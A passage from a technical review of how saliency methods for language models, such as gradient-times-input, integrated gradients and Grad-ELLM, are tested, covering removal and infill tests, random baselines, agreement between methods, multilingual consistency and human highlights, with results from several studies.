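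The study concluded that gradient-based explanations performed best across tasks and networks. That conclusion also covers other properties, such as agreement with human highlights and how well the scores reveal the model's confidence. It groups plain gradients with gradient-times-input, under either kind of pooling, so a developer can't use it to choose among these scores.

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, applied the same idea to translation. They scored source words with integrated gradients, using a zero baseline and 300 steps, and added up each word's scores over the whole translation. They then altered between one and five words per sentence and measured the fall in BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a reference. They altered words in three ways:

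- deleting the word;
- replacing its embedding with zeros;
- swapping it for another word of the same part of speech, which keeps the sentence grammatical but makes it nonsensical.

Deletion did the most damage and swapping the least, but integrated gradients found the most damaging words under all three changes. In Chinese-to-English translation with a transformer, altering five words chosen by integrated gradients lowered BLEU over 4 points more than altering random words, and about 1 point more than altering the words that attention ranked highest. Altering random nouns, verbs and adjectives lowered BLEU only slightly more than altering random words of any kind, so integrated gradients was doing more than picking content words.

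The scores also helped identify source words that the system had failed to translate properly, and did so better than the other methods tested. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on removing or replacing words in the sentence. However, the study didn't test plain gradient-times-input.

### Damage or importance

A classifier trained on complete reviews may never have seen one with a fifth of its words missing, so its output may fall because the text is broken rather than because the missing words were important. Suppose deleting the four highest-scoring words lowers a probability by 0.40, but deleting four random words lowers it by 0.35. The comprehensiveness score of 0.40 is then very weak evidence that the saliency method found the important words.

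Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show that raw comprehensiveness scores can be misleading. They measured comprehensiveness for the reasoning steps that language models write before an answer, in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. They compared each raw score with a fixed threshold and with scores from random removals. The two comparisons gave different results in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only the fixed threshold gave a favourable one. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, raw comprehensiveness was 0.95, but the selected steps beat random ones only 19% of the time.

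Results also depend on whether tokens are deleted or masked. Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on film-review sentences, keeping the top tokens and either deleting the rest or masking them with "unknown word" tokens. Gradient scores beat random selection 52.8% of the time with deletion, but only 22.0% with masking. Basu and Chakraborty explain that masking makes generative models produce degenerate outputs. If many of these outputs are identical, the comparison will also look worse than chance, because the test counts ties as losses.

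Removing a word can also understate its importance, as when either "dreadful" or "unwatchable" is enough for a negative verdict. Something similar happens inside an attention head, where the weights always add up to 1. When one word loses weight, the others gain it and may compensate for the loss. *GIM* (2025) argues that this "self-repair" makes both removal tests and gradient methods underestimate the parts of the model that produced the original weights. Its method corrects for self-repair during backpropagation, and the paper reports more faithful scores on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

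### Making the test fairer

One response to the objection is to train the model on text with parts missing, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Basu and Chakraborty describe a 2025 method called F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing the explanations. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) goes further by building a model whose faithfulness can be measured with little computation, then searching directly for the explanations that score best.

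However, fine-tuning changes the model. Basu and Chakraborty object that testing the fine-tuned model shows whether explanations would be faithful if the model handled altered text well, while a developer wants to know whether they are faithful to the model already in use. They also say fine-tuning takes hours per dataset. Retraining a model after removing its most important words from the data can hide how much the old model relied on them. If every review lost "dreadful" but kept "unwatchable", the new model could learn to rely on "unwatchable" and perform just as well, even if the old model had relied on "dreadful".

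Replacing the removed text with other words leaves the model unchanged. The swaps used by He and colleagues do this, as does a method that Basu and Chakraborty call retrieval infill, which takes replacement tokens from other texts in the same dataset and excludes those that would give away the label. The text keeps its length, but it may become gibberish, and the replacement words can introduce new evidence.

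Their other remedy is to compare each highlight with random selections of the same size, which suffer similar damage. They keep the top 20% of tokens, alter the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{altered text}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

The win rate is the share of 50 random selections that the highlight beats, so a method no better than chance should win about half the time.

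In one example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty text. The highlighted words are "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting everything else gives a score of 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the score's increase over the empty text. The highlight beats 92% of random selections. With the same model and highlight, filling the gaps with other words gives a score of 0.61, which preserves only 39% of the increase, and the highlight beats only 68% of random selections.

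### Keeping the same amount of text

Another way to reduce the damage is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their saliency scores. Zhao and Shan's 2024 test treats each score as the probability of keeping that token's embedding. A token with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the altered texts and becomes a zero vector in the rest.

The test measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the change, it uses the Hellinger distance:

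$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Let $H_0$ be the distance when all the input embeddings are zero. The sufficiency score, Soft-NS, is $(H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})/H_0$, with negative values set to zero, where $H_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance when the important words are kept. The comprehensiveness score, Soft-NC, is $H_{\text{remove}}/H_0$, where $H_{\text{remove}}$ is the distance when the saliency scores give the probability of removal instead. If $H_0$ is 0.8, $H_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.2 and $H_{\text{remove}}$ is 0.4, then Soft-NS is 0.75 and Soft-NC is 0.50. Higher is better for both.

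Huang and Chan, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the Soft-NS test rewards high word scores regardless of which words receive them. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1 8B, gradient-times-input kept an average of 19 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.086, while random scores kept 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Only the paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores, keeping 62 words with a Soft-NS of 0.138.

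The remedy is to raise all the scores in a text to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.36 keep about two of four words on average. For a target of 0.7, α is 0.5 and the scores become 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The order stays the same, but every method keeps 70% of the words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

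Probabilities can't be negative, so signed scores need rescaling before this test can use them. Huang and Chan computed gradient-times-input with the default settings of Inseq, a library for explaining generative models, and don't specify how those settings pool the products over embedding dimensions. Their results therefore may not apply to the signed dot product.

### Gradient-times-input against Grad-ELLM

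Huang and Chan compared nine methods on Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and eight of them on Llama-3.1 70B. Their five datasets covered film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about stories, and biographies for the model to continue. The table gives averages over all five datasets for the two controlled tests. The ordinary deletion and insertion tests cover only the reviews and BoolQ, and measure how often the predicted label changes.

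| Test | Model | Gradient-times-input | Its rank | Random | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping words (controlled) | Llama 8B | .504 | 2nd (tied) of 9 | .427 | DeepLIFT, .505 |
| Keeping words (controlled) | Mistral 7B | .467 | 1st (tied) of 9 | .365 | Tied with plain gradients |
| Keeping words (controlled) | Llama 70B | .595 | 4th of 8 | .510 | Attention, .619 |
| Removing words (controlled) | Llama 8B | .878 | 3rd (tied) of 9 | .779 | Grad-ELLM, .919 |
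| Removing words (controlled) | Mistral 7B | .493 | 8th of 9 | .499 | Grad-ELLM, .520 |
| Removing words (controlled) | Llama 70B | .372 | 6th of 8 | .377 | Grad-ELLM, .420 |
| Deletion | Llama 8B | .265 | 5th of 9 | .231 | Value Zeroing, .286 |
| Deletion | Mistral 7B | .260 | 5th of 9 | .238 | Attention, .302 |
| Insertion (lower is better) | Llama 8B | .144 | 2nd of 9 | .213 | DeepLIFT, .142 |
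| Insertion (lower is better) | Mistral 7B | .142 | 3rd of 9 | .224 | Plain gradients, .140 |

DeepLIFT is a gradient-like method that compares the network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a baseline input. Value Zeroing sets token representations inside the model to zero and measures the effect, so it has an advantage in removal tests.

Gradient-times-input does well when the test keeps the important words and less well when it removes them. Huang and Chan suggest that it concentrates its scores on a few important words. These may be enough to support a prediction, but the rest of the text often still supports it after they are removed. Grad-ELLM spreads its scores more widely, so removing the words it scores highest takes out more of this other evidence.

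Grad-ELLM's wins in the removal test need some qualification, because Huang and Chan, who developed the method, tuned it using the same measures as in the comparison. For each dataset and model, they tried five settings for the number of layers it combines and chose the best.

Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama 8B also depends entirely on BoolQ, where it scored 2.398 and gradient-times-input scored 2.195. Removing words can disturb the model more than zeroing the whole input does, so these scores can exceed 1 and dominate the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls to fourth place. The averages are then about .568 for Value Zeroing, .567 for attention, .552 for DeepLIFT, .550 for Grad-ELLM and .549 for gradient-times-input.

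Multiplying by the embedding made almost no difference on the two smaller models, where the average controlled scores for plain gradients and gradient-times-input differed by at most .004. On Llama 70B, plain gradients did slightly better in both tests. *Jacobian Scopes* found a similarly small difference, though not for the signed dot product.

Huang and Chan also repeated the controlled tests with the attention weights held at their values for the original text. The model then can't redirect its attention when words disappear, which prevents the self-repair that *GIM* describes. With the weights fixed on Llama 8B, gradient-times-input ranked second for keeping words and third for removing them, while Grad-ELLM fell to seventh in the removal test. This version suits gradient-times-input better because it alters the model's computation less. But a model in normal use does redirect its attention,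 so these results are weaker evidence of what editing the text would do.

No method did well when little text remained. On film-review sentences with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept roughly 50% to 65% of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the model needs more context. Either would make it risky to treat the top few words as a complete explanation.

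### Deletion and infill in ICE

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, with 500 texts per task. They compared attention with a gradient score but don't specify whether they multiplied the gradient by the embedding. Their results therefore concern gradient methods in general. These are the win rates, in percent, when they deleted everything except the top 20% of tokens:

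| Model | Attention, short reviews | Gradient, short reviews | Attention, long reviews | Gradient, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 42.6 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 55.4 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 47.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |

A seventh model, DeepSeek, had a gradient win rate of 40.5% on short reviews and about 70% on long ones. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that attention is better for short sentiment texts and that either method works for long ones. Their table supports the conclusion about short texts, but neither method worked on long texts for GPT-2, LFM2 or Llama 3.1, where both did about as well as chance or worse.

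Across all four tasks, 18 of the 56 win rates under deletion were below 50%. Fourteen of those came from the gradient score, which did worse than random selection in half of its 28 tests. Basu and Chakraborty report that it often gave the highest score to a function word at the start of a sentence. On Llama 3.1, for example, it selected "a" for a phrase like "gorgeous, witty, seductive".

A high gradient at "a" could still correctly measure sensitivity, as with the L2 norm in our film example. In a generative model, every later position can also use the first token, so changing it can affect the whole computation. But keeping "a" and deleting the adjectives doesn't preserve a positive verdict, so highlighting "a" wouldn't help a developer find what caused that verdict.

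Replacing deletion with infill usually changed the results little. For attention on short texts, the median gap between the two tests was 1.7 percentage points, but some gaps were much larger. In the sentence-inference task on Llama 3.2, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under infill, while the gradient score's barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. On long reviews with the same model, infill raised attention's win rate from 71.3% to 91.8%, probably because deleting 80% of a long review damages the text badly.

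Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between deletion and infill as a sign that the result is reliable. This is sensible, but both operations alter the same 80% of the tokens, so they can share errors. The measure also tests only whether the top tokens are sufficient, not whether they are necessary.

### Averaging over every possible replacement

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids choosing a replacement word by considering all of them. For a prompt *p* and a response *r*, it scores the token at position μ as

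$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ without the value of token } \mu)}$$

The denominator leaves the position in place but treats its token as unknown. To calculate it, the method puts each vocabulary entry $v$ in that position, finds the probability of the same response, and takes a weighted average:

$$\sum_v P(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at } \mu)\; P(v \mid \text{the rest of } p)$$

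Each weight is the probability that $v$ would occur there, given the words on both sides. A language model normally predicts only from the words before a position, so the method uses Bayes' rule to include the words after it. If the response has a probability of 0.20 with the real token and an average probability of 0.05 with the alternatives, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. A negative score means other plausible tokens would have made the response more likely.

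This answers much of the objection about unnatural text, because implausible replacements get little weight. It also changes what the score measures. In "once upon a time", for example, "upon" is easy to guess from the other words, so most of the weight falls on "upon" itself, and its score will usually be close to zero even if the model relies on it. Gradient-times-input instead compares the token with a zero vector, which removes the whole embedding, including the information that could be guessed from context.

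The paper compares its method with gradient-times-input and four others: LIME, occlusion, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, and ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. It tests them on six models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters and measures infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It reports that its own method was better than the others or close to them in most cases. It charts the results for each model and prompt but gives no overall score or rank for gradient-times-input.

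Even with a ranking, seven prompts would be weak evidence. The deletion test also works by replacing tokens, which may favour a method that averages over replacements. That method needs a lot of compute because it tries every vocabulary entry at every position. The paper measures its compute use in GPU-hours, while Huang and Chan computed gradient-times-input for a film review in 0.63 seconds on Llama 8B.

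### How stable the rankings are

The ranking of methods changes with almost every choice in the test. On Mistral, gradient-times-input tied for first when the test kept important words but came eighth of nine when it removed them. The choice of replacement also matters. In *Jacobian Scopes*, integrated gradients lost its lead when padding tokens were used as the replacement.

Text length can reverse the order even for one model and one way of removing words. Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT on short and long film reviews, measuring how much of the prediction survived when they kept the top tokens:

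| Method on BERT | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 0.182 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.492 | 0.149 |
| Attention | 0.398 | 0.385 |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0.519 |

The gradient score ranked last on short reviews and first on long ones. On short reviews, LIME's highlights were significantly better than random in only 11.4% of texts, and the other methods' highlights in none, so the ranking on short reviews is less meaningful than the gaps between methods make it look.

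The gradient score's win rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on the inference task, it was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% with three different prompts. GPT-2 answered only 31 to 34% of these three-way questions correctly, which is about chance, so these results may be weak evidence about models that can do the task.

In Huang and Chan's study, gradient-times-input beat random scores in tests that kept the important words, on all five datasets and with both of the smaller models. In tests that removed those words, it did worse than random in four of the ten combinations of model and dataset, three of them on film reviews. The method is therefore more reliable for finding a few words that support a prediction than for finding everything the prediction depends on.

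Developers can run the test on the model and texts they are using instead of relying on a published ranking. Basu and Chakraborty recommend altering the text in at least two ways, each with random selections for comparison. With 50 random selections, the test takes about 50 times as much computation as a single removal, but in their experiments it took only about 15 minutes for 500 texts on one consumer graphics card.

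## Agreement between methods and with human highlights

Two other designs leave the text intact. One compares the saliency maps that different methods give for the same prediction, and the other compares a map with the words that annotators marked. Neither measures a map's accuracy, because neither checks which words the model used. For example, if a sentiment classifier relies on "7 out of 10", two methods that both highlight "charming" are wrong about the model, even though they agree with each other and probably with the annotators.

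Comparing methods shows whether a developer's conclusion depends on the choice of method. Agreement between saliency maps and human highlights measures plausibility, and a faithful method may score badly on it.

### How much methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most of them meant that the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost all thought that the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable.

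Different measures of agreement can give different results for the same two rankings. For "not a good film", the dot product ranks the words "not", "a", "film", "good", and the L2 norm ranks them "a", "not", "good", "film". The rankings put four of the six pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order. Kendall's τ, a standard rank correlation, is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs, (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. But both rankings have the same top two words. If we rank the dot products by absolute size instead, "good" enters the top two and the methods share only "not".

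Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort news texts by topic and compared six methods on the 11 words with the largest absolute scores, a quarter of the average text. Plain gradients and gradient-times-input shared 61% of those words, while random selections would share about 25%. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top words held the same position in both lists.

They also tested a network that predicts the risk of reoffending from seven features. Gradient-times-input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, and plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This would be expected if the first pair measures contribution and the second measures sensitivity.

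Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared full rankings on DistilBERT and on a bidirectional LSTM. They did not test gradient-times-input itself, but tested close relatives, including Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Both approximate Shapley values, Grad-SHAP using integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP using DeepLIFT. The table gives the average Kendall's τ for film reviews (SST-2) and sentence inference (SNLI).

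| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, SST-2 | LSTM, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI | LSTM, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP | .50 | .97 | .39 | .65 |
| DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP | .45 | .87 | .56 | .58 |
| Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | .04 | .81 | .09 | .22 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | .05 | .87 | .10 | .25 |
| Integrated gradients, LIME | .29 | .50 | .15 | .27 |

On DistilBERT, only methods that share an implementation agreed even moderately. The near-zero correlation between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is the most worrying result, because both are supposed to approximate the same quantity. If both do target that quantity, at least one approximates it badly. The high correlations for the LSTM on film reviews may mean that this classifier is close to linear, since methods that measure contribution give the same scores on linear models.

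Disagreement between methods is weaker evidence of error when they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a value function (the rule for what the model returns when features are missing), a baseline, a path and a distribution of altered inputs. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP, for example, compute different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units of text. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy all three of linearity, conservation and a criterion resembling faithfulness.

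### How many tokens to highlight

Most comparisons look only at the top *k* tokens, for a chosen number *k*. The data scientists in the interviews typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) point out that agreement tends to rise with *k*. If *k* equals the length of the sentence, any two methods agree perfectly. A fixed *k* also ignores gaps in the scores, so it may cut off a token that scores nearly as high as the last one included.

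They propose choosing the number separately for every text and method. Their rule highlights a token if its score is

1. higher than the scores of both its neighbours, and
2. higher than the mean score in the text.

For example, if seven tokens have the invented scores −0.1, 0.9, −0.6, −0.05, −0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, the local peaks are 0.9, −0.05 and 0.2. All three exceed the mean of −0.12, so the rule highlights them all, including the token with −0.05, which counts slightly against the prediction. If we compute the threshold from the positive scores only, it rises to 0.55 and the rule highlights only the token with 0.9.

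The first condition prevents one strong phrase from using up all the highlights. It also prevents the rule from ever highlighting two neighbouring tokens, so it could highlight at most one word of "not good". Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated tokens may not match the way people group words into phrases.

To compare two methods, they count a token as 1 if both methods select it and as ½ if only one does, then divide the total by the number of tokens that at least one method selected. The result is 0.5 when the selections have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. If both methods select equally many tokens and the agreement is *A*, the share of tokens in common is

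$$2 - \frac{1}{A}$$

An agreement of 0.61 therefore means that about 36% of the tokens are shared, much less than the 61% that Krishna and colleagues found with a different measure.

### Determiners, nouns and phrases

Two methods may pick different words from the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested how much of the disagreement between methods this explains. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators marked the words that justify each label. They fine-tuned ten copies of DistilBERT and analysed the one whose scores differed least from those of the others.

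The comparison included LIME and Partition SHAP, which both alter the text, as well as plain gradients, gradient-times-input, and integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. Without that multiplication, integrated gradients is only an average of the gradients along the path. The plain-gradient scores behave like a gradient norm, since leaving out negative scores didn't change how many tokens the rule selected.

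When the top four tokens were selected, the methods fell into two groups. LIME, Partition SHAP and plain gradients tended to select the same classes of words as the annotators, while gradient-times-input and the two path methods tended to select different ones. Of 36 statistical comparisons between the groups, 25 were significant. No differences within either group were significant.

Kamp and colleagues then looked at 1,963 noun phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". Plain gradients picked the noun in 1,951 of them, while gradient-times-input picked the determiner in about half (899). Choosing between the two words at random would also pick the determiner about half the time. The result is therefore better evidence that gradient-times-input lacks the plain gradient's strong preference for nouns than that it has a systematic preference for determiners, as Kamp and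 colleagues conclude.

Its punctuation scores are consistent with the same interpretation. About 10% of its top four tokens were punctuation marks, close to the 8% or so expected from random selection, since the texts average 24 tokens and normally contain two full stops. Kamp and colleagues suggest instead that these marks may indicate the approximate location of an important word. The LayerNorm problem described earlier could make DistilBERT's dot products nearly as uninformative as random selection.

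To compare phrases, Kamp and colleagues used a program called a shallow parser to divide each text into short, non-overlapping phrases, 15 on average. A phrase counted as selected if the method selected any of its tokens. With the peak rule, agreement averaged 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases across all pairs of methods. They estimated chance agreement at 0.54 and 0.57 respectively, so the improvement over chance seemed larger for phrases.

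Those chance levels assume four selected tokens, but the peak rule selected about seven for gradient-times-input. Selecting more tokens raises agreement by chance, especially for phrases. Kamp and colleagues therefore built a baseline by shuffling each method's scores within every text, applying the same rule, and measuring how well the shuffled scores agreed with the originals. Averaged over the six methods, this baseline is 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The actual agreement is about 0.03 higher for both, so chance accounts for most of the apparent advantage of phrases.

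The table shows the results for tokens. The range covers a method's agreement with each of the other five.

| Method | Tokens selected, mean threshold | Shuffled | Other methods | Tokens selected, positive threshold | Shuffled | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | .56 | .56–.78 | 3.3 | .55 | .55–.81 |
| LIME | 5.3 | .57 | .57–.78 | 3.6 | .55 | .55–.81 |
| Plain gradients | 4.6 | .56 | .58–.68 | 4.6 | .56 | .58–.68 |
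| Gradient-times-input | 6.8 | .59 | .56–.60 | 3.5 | .55 | .55–.58 |
| Path-averaged gradients | 7.3 | .60 | .58–.59 | 3.5 | .55 | .55–.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.7 | .58 | .58–.64 | 3.8 | .55 | .57–.65 |

When the threshold was the mean of all scores, some methods agreed less with gradient-times-input than its own shuffled scores did. The same happened with phrases, where the shuffled baseline was .68 and agreement with other methods ranged from .64 to .69. Negative scores lower the mean, so minor peaks pass the threshold, as in the seven-token example.

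Computing the threshold from positive scores removed this failure, but only by a small margin. The lowest agreement for gradient-times-input still only equals its baseline, and the highest, .58, corresponds to about 28% of tokens in common, compared with 18% for shuffled scores. The 2023 study reported that the peak rule mainly improved the agreement of gradient-times-input and path-averaged gradients. These results weaken that conclusion, because the rule selected more tokens for those two methods than for any other, and selecting more tokens raises agreement by itself.

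These rankings use signed scores. Absolute scores might have done better, as in the shortcut tests on BERT, but Kamp and colleagues did not test them.

### The same sentence in several languages

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, by Zaman and Belinkov (2022), compares a method's scores for a sentence with its scores for a translation, using a multilingual model. A faithful method should give similar scores to corresponding words. For example, the English "8pm" should score about as high as the German "20" and "Uhr" together. Because the translations are natural sentences, this test avoids the damaged text that removal tests create.

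The study trained multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a similar model, to judge in English whether one sentence follows from another. It then correlated the saliency scores for English with those for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A separate test on e-SNLI, with English BERT models, measured how highly each method ranked the words that annotators had marked. The measure, mean average precision, is 1 if all the marked words come first. In both tests, the methods explained either the score of the predicted class or the loss for the correct label.

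| Score | Languages, top class | Languages, loss | Annotators, top class | Annotators, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input, mean of products | .059 | .076 | .395 | .397 |
| Gradient-times-input, L2 norm of products | .720 | .721 | .651 | .653 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | .566 | .567 | .653 | .655 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | .188 | .244 | .473 | .465 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | .610 | .564 | .633 | .599 |
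| Length of the embedding alone | .697 | .697 | .437 | .437 |
| LIME | .042 | .068 | .407 | .400 |
| Removing one word at a time | .148 | .205 | .547 | .476 |

The mean of the products ranks words in the same order as the dot product. The mean's correlation across languages was close to zero, while the L2 norm of the same products had the highest of all. Zaman and Belinkov recommend gradient-times-input with L2 pooling for the most faithful explanations.

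The row for embedding length makes this conclusion doubtful, because that score reached .697 without using the gradient or the prediction. A word and its translation tend to have similar frequencies and grammatical roles, so their embeddings may have similar lengths whatever the model does with them. The L2 norm of the products depends partly on embedding length, and much of its .720 may come from that length. The test can reveal an unstable method, but a stable one may only be measuring a fixed property of the words.

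Low correlations are also hard to interpret, because the model may rely on different words in different languages, and a faithful method should then give different maps. Even the scores from removing a word, which directly measure its effect on the prediction, correlated only weakly across languages. Average correlations over all the methods were .14 to .27 in the languages the models handled worse (Thai, Swahili and Urdu), compared with .36 to .41 in the main four languages.

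For gradient-times-input, the choice between top class and loss mattered much less than pooling, but it noticeably changed some of the other results. Integrated gradients with L2 pooling did worse with the loss in both tests. With mean pooling, the loss improved integrated gradients' correlation across languages, possibly because a model may predict different labels for a sentence and its translation. The top-class scores then explain two different answers, while the loss always refers to the correct label. For a developer investigating a misclassification, however, the loss explains the correct label rather than the one the model predicted.

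### Human highlights as a yardstick

L2 pooling also raised gradient-times-input's agreement with the annotators from .395 to .651. Embedding length alone scored only .437, so it can't fully explain the improvement. But multiplying by the embedding didn't help, since the plain gradient's norm scored .653.

The ranking of methods varies even on the same dataset. Zaman and Belinkov found that LIME scored far below plain gradients, while Kamp and colleagues found in 2023 that LIME and Partition SHAP agreed with annotators better than the gradient methods did. The two studies used different models and measures. Zaman and Belinkov also fitted LIME to only 50 altered copies of each text, which is very few given that Bastings and colleagues saw LIME improve as the number rose from 100 to 1,000.

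The quality of human highlights also depends on the annotators. For *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark important words in 100 film-review sentences and 100 common-sense questions. Among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of submissions for the questions had no words marked, although the instructions said such work would be rejected. Among those with rates above 95%, the figure fell to 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word or seemed to choose words at random.

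Chiang and Lee then selected reliable workers and varied the instructions. When asked which words would lower their confidence if removed, workers marked 21% of the words in film reviews. When shown examples with whole phrases marked, workers marked 45%, and the share of stop words such as "the" among the marked words rose from 10% to 28%.

These differences changed which method agreed better with the human highlights, as measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement). Under the removal instructions, integrated gradients scored .47 and the gradient's L2 norm .42. With the phrase examples, integrated gradients fell to .34 while the gradient norm stayed at .41. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from 100 sentences and use the best match among three annotators, but the ranking clearly depends on the instructions, so a study's choice of instructions could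 favour either method.

According to Chiang and Lee, the original e-SNLI paper gives detailed instructions but not the workers' qualifications. The e-SNLI annotators explained the correct label, while a saliency map usually explains the model's prediction. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), which studies human highlights with BERT-style and generative models, notes that token-level explanations vary between raters, whether human or program.

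Neely and colleagues still suggest trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This helps if the goal is an explanation that a content moderator can use, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies if the goal is to find faults in a model.

### Whether agreement is evidence of faithfulness

The case for treating agreement between methods as evidence of faithfulness comes from science, where a result is more credible if different kinds of experiment confirm it. Kamp and colleagues (2024) argue that if one method disagrees with most others, the majority is more likely to be faithful. On this basis, they speculate that gradient-times-input and path-averaged gradients were among the less faithful methods they tested. The poor results of gradient-times-input on BERT's planted shortcuts support their speculation about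 that method.

Agreement between methods supports their results only if the methods fail for different reasons, and many popular methods don't. In the same shortcut tests, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave nearly the same results as gradient-times-input on BERT. A developer who checked one against the other would probably have found close agreement, even though both often missed the shortcut.

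The multilingual study has an even clearer case in guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, which had identical results in every test with L2 pooling. Guided backpropagation, a method from image recognition, changes the gradient only where it passes through a ReLU. BERT and XLM-R use GELU instead, so guided backpropagation returns the plain gradient. A majority vote that included both would count one method twice. LIME and Partition SHAP, the pair with the highest agreement in the DistilBERT study, aren't identical, but both alter the text, so a model's unusual reaction to altered text could distort both methods' scores in the same way.

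Neely and colleagues object to using agreement as a test. The practice goes back to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, who judged attention weights by their correlation with gradient-times-input and with the effects of removing single words. Later papers presented higher correlations as evidence that their attention weights were more faithful. Neely and colleagues argue that this assumes one ideal ranking, and that the established methods don't agree well enough on DistilBERT to define one. They also show a review sentence for which most heat maps highlight roughly the same words, but the average correlation between the rankings is 0.01. Much of the disagreement between full rankings can come from the order of unimportant words.

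Agreement also depends on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control during training. If a model trained this way produces matching maps, it may be easier to explain than the original, which could be useful, but the methods haven't become better at explaining the original. A developer would still need another test to check whether the maps are right.

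*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* stresses that, with generative models, a single method gives different maps for different attribution questions. A comparison of two methods on a generated answer must therefore use the same output tokens, the same target (such as a logit or a summed log-probability) and the same part of the text that can receive scores. The agreement figures in this section come from LSTMs and BERT-style classifiers with a single output to explain, so they aren't reliable estimates for a language model that writes a long answer.

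Agreement is most informative when methods with different weaknesses are applied to the same output. If a gradient norm and a word-replacement test both identify "7 out of 10" as important, the result is less likely to be due entirely to noisy gradients or to text damaged by the replacement. The developer can then change the rating and run the classifier again to see whether its output changes.
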